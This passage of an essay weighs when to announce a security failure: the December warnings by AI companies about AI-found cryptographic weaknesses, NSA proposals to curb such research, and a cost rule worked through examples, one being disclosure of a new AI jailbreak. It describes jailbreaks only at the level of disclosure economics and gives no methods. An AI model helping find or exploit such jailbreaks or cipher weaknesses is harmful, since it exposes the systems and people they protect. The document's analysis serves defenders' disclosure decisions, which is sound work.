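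That argument is about publishing methods. When a warning doesn't reveal a method, a slow fix can be a reason to give it. A warning can give defenders at most a week's head start if the fix is a week away. But if replacing the safeguard will take ten years, people have to start long before they see any attacks, and they won't start unless someone tells them the safeguard has failed.

Good evidence supports withholding the method. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) found that fully disclosing software flaws, compared with limited disclosure, made attacks spread faster and further and raised the risk of a first attack. In December 2025, attackers used published code for a flaw called React2Shell to target more than 50 organisations within hours, according to SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*. But neither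 example compares limited disclosure with silence.

The people who choose between announcing a failure and staying silent may also have the wrong incentives. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* reports Swire's argument, from a later article, that system owners consider their competitive position as well as security, so they may disclose far less or far more than would be best for society. The owner of a failed safeguard may lose customers by admitting the failure. An AI company that breaks someone else's safeguard is tempted to announce it, because the news advertises its model.

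### The argument over the December warnings

Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses privately to the government before warning the public, and left the methods out of the public warnings. They consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. The companies argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that laboratories outside the United States are also doing such research. They are strengthening their models' safeguards against helping anyone develop similar attacks.

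The NSA wants tighter control over the research itself. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the agency has proposed rules to AI companies and is considering security clearances for sensitive work, limits on how far commercial users can probe ciphers with AI, and a first look at any significant findings. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would become formal rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the government is right to make such decisions.

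The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that responsible disclosure is essential when a discovery could threaten systems in use and people need time to prepare. But she opposes slowing research, and argues that nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a handful of laboratories. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

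Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, and to have NIST speak for it publicly instead of the NSA. He understands that the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy and could lose access to further information if they speak. But he fears that if people lack solid facts, they will rush through a huge upgrade without the years of planning that companies did before 2000 to correct how their computers stored dates. A rushed upgrade costs more and can knock important systems offline.

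On 6 December, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, warned that a curve called BLS12-381, which protects part of the network, was "no longer comfortably safe". Torpey reports in *Ethereum Founder Says Part of the Network's Cryptography Is 'No Longer Comfortably Safe'* (2026) that Buterin relied on rumours from people who had been right before, and didn't know how much weaker the curve was. Buterin complained that people with direct knowledge would not "say useful things directly". Their vagueness did harm, because somebody responsible for a network worth billions had to choose between repeating rumours and saying nothing, while attackers could read the rumours too.

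Knodel thinks responsible communication sometimes means waiting. That was good advice for the lattice results, since people panicked for days over a finding that turned out to threaten nothing. It is harder to apply to the private discoveries, because the government had already confirmed that they affect cryptography in use.

Some of these disagreements are about facts, above all how soon a rival would find the weaknesses anyway. One of Reuters' sources put Chinese models 90 days behind American ones. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the cryptocurrency investor Nic Carter, who expects China's open-weight models to make the same discoveries after six to nine months. Mowshowitz predicts about twelve. If the gap is only three months, withholding the methods won't protect anyone who needs years to replace their encryption, and pausing research would help just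 as little. Carter adds that America's adversaries are unlikely to disclose what they find.

Mowshowitz thinks a pause could gain a few months to a year or two, but nobody would know in advance what was going to break, or when. He would still accept a pause if the consequences of a break were bad enough.

People also disagree about how the public reacts to a warning with no details. Soghoian sees panic, while Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thinks people are reading too much into advisories that describe a long-term priority, not an emergency. Records of how quickly companies upgrade, and how many systems fail during the upgrades, could eventually settle this.

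Better facts would help less in deciding whom to trust. The NSA protects American systems but also breaks other people's codes, so it could benefit from keeping an attack secret. Soghoian says much of the cryptography community regards it as a malicious actor, and people who see it that way will not be reassured when it says there is no immediate threat. NIST has a better reputation, but it standardised Dual_EC_DRBG, which Kostyuk and Landau (2022) call a serious failure. Knodel would rely on independent cryptographers and established disclosure procedures. This works only if they know what was found and are allowed to talk about it, which is what Soghoian is asking for.

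### A rule for deciding

A finder should announce a failure if

B > Δ × L,

where B is the harm that defenders avert by acting earlier, Δ is the added chance that an attacker gets the method before the fix, and L is the loss if one does.

Whether an announcement helps depends on how fast attackers search and how long the fix takes. Suppose attackers find a working attack at a steady rate of r per year, and the fix takes T years. The chance that they find one before the fix is 1 − e^(−rT). An announcement raises r and shortens T, so if the loss is the same either way, it reduces the danger only if it reduces r × T. If it doubles r, it must cut T by more than half.

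The three cases below use invented figures, except where the text gives a source.

### A software flaw with a fix due in a week

A software maker will release a fix in seven days, whatever anyone announces. If an attacker gets the method before then, the damage will be £100 million. Once the fix is out, attackers will work out the flaw from it within a day, and owners who are slow to install it will lose another £20 million.

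If the maker stays silent, an attacker has a 1.7% chance of finding the flaw during the week, the rate at which second finders reported serious Android flaws. Naming the product makes the search three times as fast and raises the chance to about 5.0%. The added 3.3 percentage points of risk cost 0.033 × £100 million, or £3.3 million. The announcement also lets owners find their copies of the program and have staff ready. If that prevents a tenth of the later damage, it saves £2 million, so the maker should stay silent for now.

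Announcing the failure becomes better than staying silent the night before the release. Twelve hours' notice adds only about a quarter of a percentage point to the risk, an expected cost of £250,000. If the notice prevents even a twentieth of the later damage, it saves £1 million.

The wording of the announcement can also change the answer. Suppose the maker gives a week's notice and says that switching off one feature blocks the attack, and enough owners switch it off to halve the damage an attacker could do that week. The total expected loss is then £20.5 million, compared with £21.7 million under silence, so announcing is better. But attackers also learn from the advice which feature to study. If this makes their search ten times as fast instead of three times, the expected loss rises to £25.9 million, and silence is better again.

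### A cipher that takes years to replace

Without a warning, owners will take eight years to replace a weak cipher, and attackers will find the weakness at a rate of 0.10 per year. The table shows how different warnings might change these figures. The last column is the average time an attacker would know how to exploit the weakness before owners finished replacing the cipher, counting zero if no attacker finds it.

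| What the finder says | Years to replace | Rate of discovery per year | Chance an attacker is first | Average time in attackers' hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 0.10 | 55% | 2.5 years |
| Some cryptography is weak | 7 | 0.11 | 54% | 2.1 years |
| Which cipher is weak and what to use instead | 4 | 0.15 | 45% | 1.0 year |
| The same, with an outline of the mathematics | 4 | 0.30 | 70% | 1.7 years |

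Naming the cipher and a replacement is the best choice here, even though it makes discovery 50% faster. Finishing the switch in four years instead of eight would cut the chance of a successful attack by 22 percentage points if the rate of discovery stayed the same, but faster discovery adds back 12. If a successful attack would cost £10 billion, the warning prevents £2.2 billion of expected harm and causes £1.2 billion.

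A vague warning hardly alerts attackers, but it gives owners little to act on. The December warnings were more useful because they named safe replacements without saying what was broken.

Publishing an outline of the mathematics does more harm than silence when attackers want a single theft that does all the damage, because it raises the chance of an attack from 55% to 70%. When they want to keep spying and the damage grows every month, even the outline is better than silence, because it leaves them less time to use the method. Replacing the safeguard early is even more valuable when spies record messages now to read later, because it limits how much more they can collect.

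A finder can also delay the warning. Suppose a few companies spend the first of the four years writing new software in private. If the finder names the cipher only after that year, attackers search at the old rate until then, and their chance of being first falls from 45% to 42%. The advantage is small, and one leak from those companies could cancel it.

### One more jailbreak

An AI model's users and attackers already know that people can jailbreak it. A researcher reports a new jailbreak privately, and the developer needs five days to fix the weakness. There is a 30% chance that an attacker finds the same method in that time and does £1 million of damage.

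News of another jailbreak might make attackers' search 1% faster. That adds about a quarter of a percentage point to the risk, which costs roughly £2,500. The benefit is also small, because the developer is already working on the repair and users have nothing to install. But a company that relies on the model might add its own checks, which could easily be worth more than £2,500, so a short announcement is probably justified.

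The researcher has a much better reason to go public if the developer ignores the private report. If the weakness goes unrepaired for 60 days, there is a 98.6% chance that an attacker will find it. If publicity forces a repair within five days, the chance drops to about 30%, which averts around £680,000 of expected damage. The damage figure is an upper estimate, because an attacker who can't find this jailbreak may find another that works as well.

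Announcing a failure after a short delay can be better when a model has survived thousands of hours of testing. Suppose an attacker has only a 1% chance of finding the successful method before the repair, but could do £50 million of damage with abilities that no open-weight model has. If news of the first success makes the search five times as fast, the chance rises to 4.9%, which adds about £2 million to the expected damage. The developer can avoid nearly all of that increase by making the repair first and announcing the failure a few days later. The owner of a cipher can't do the same, because the repair is to persuade everyone else to stop using it.
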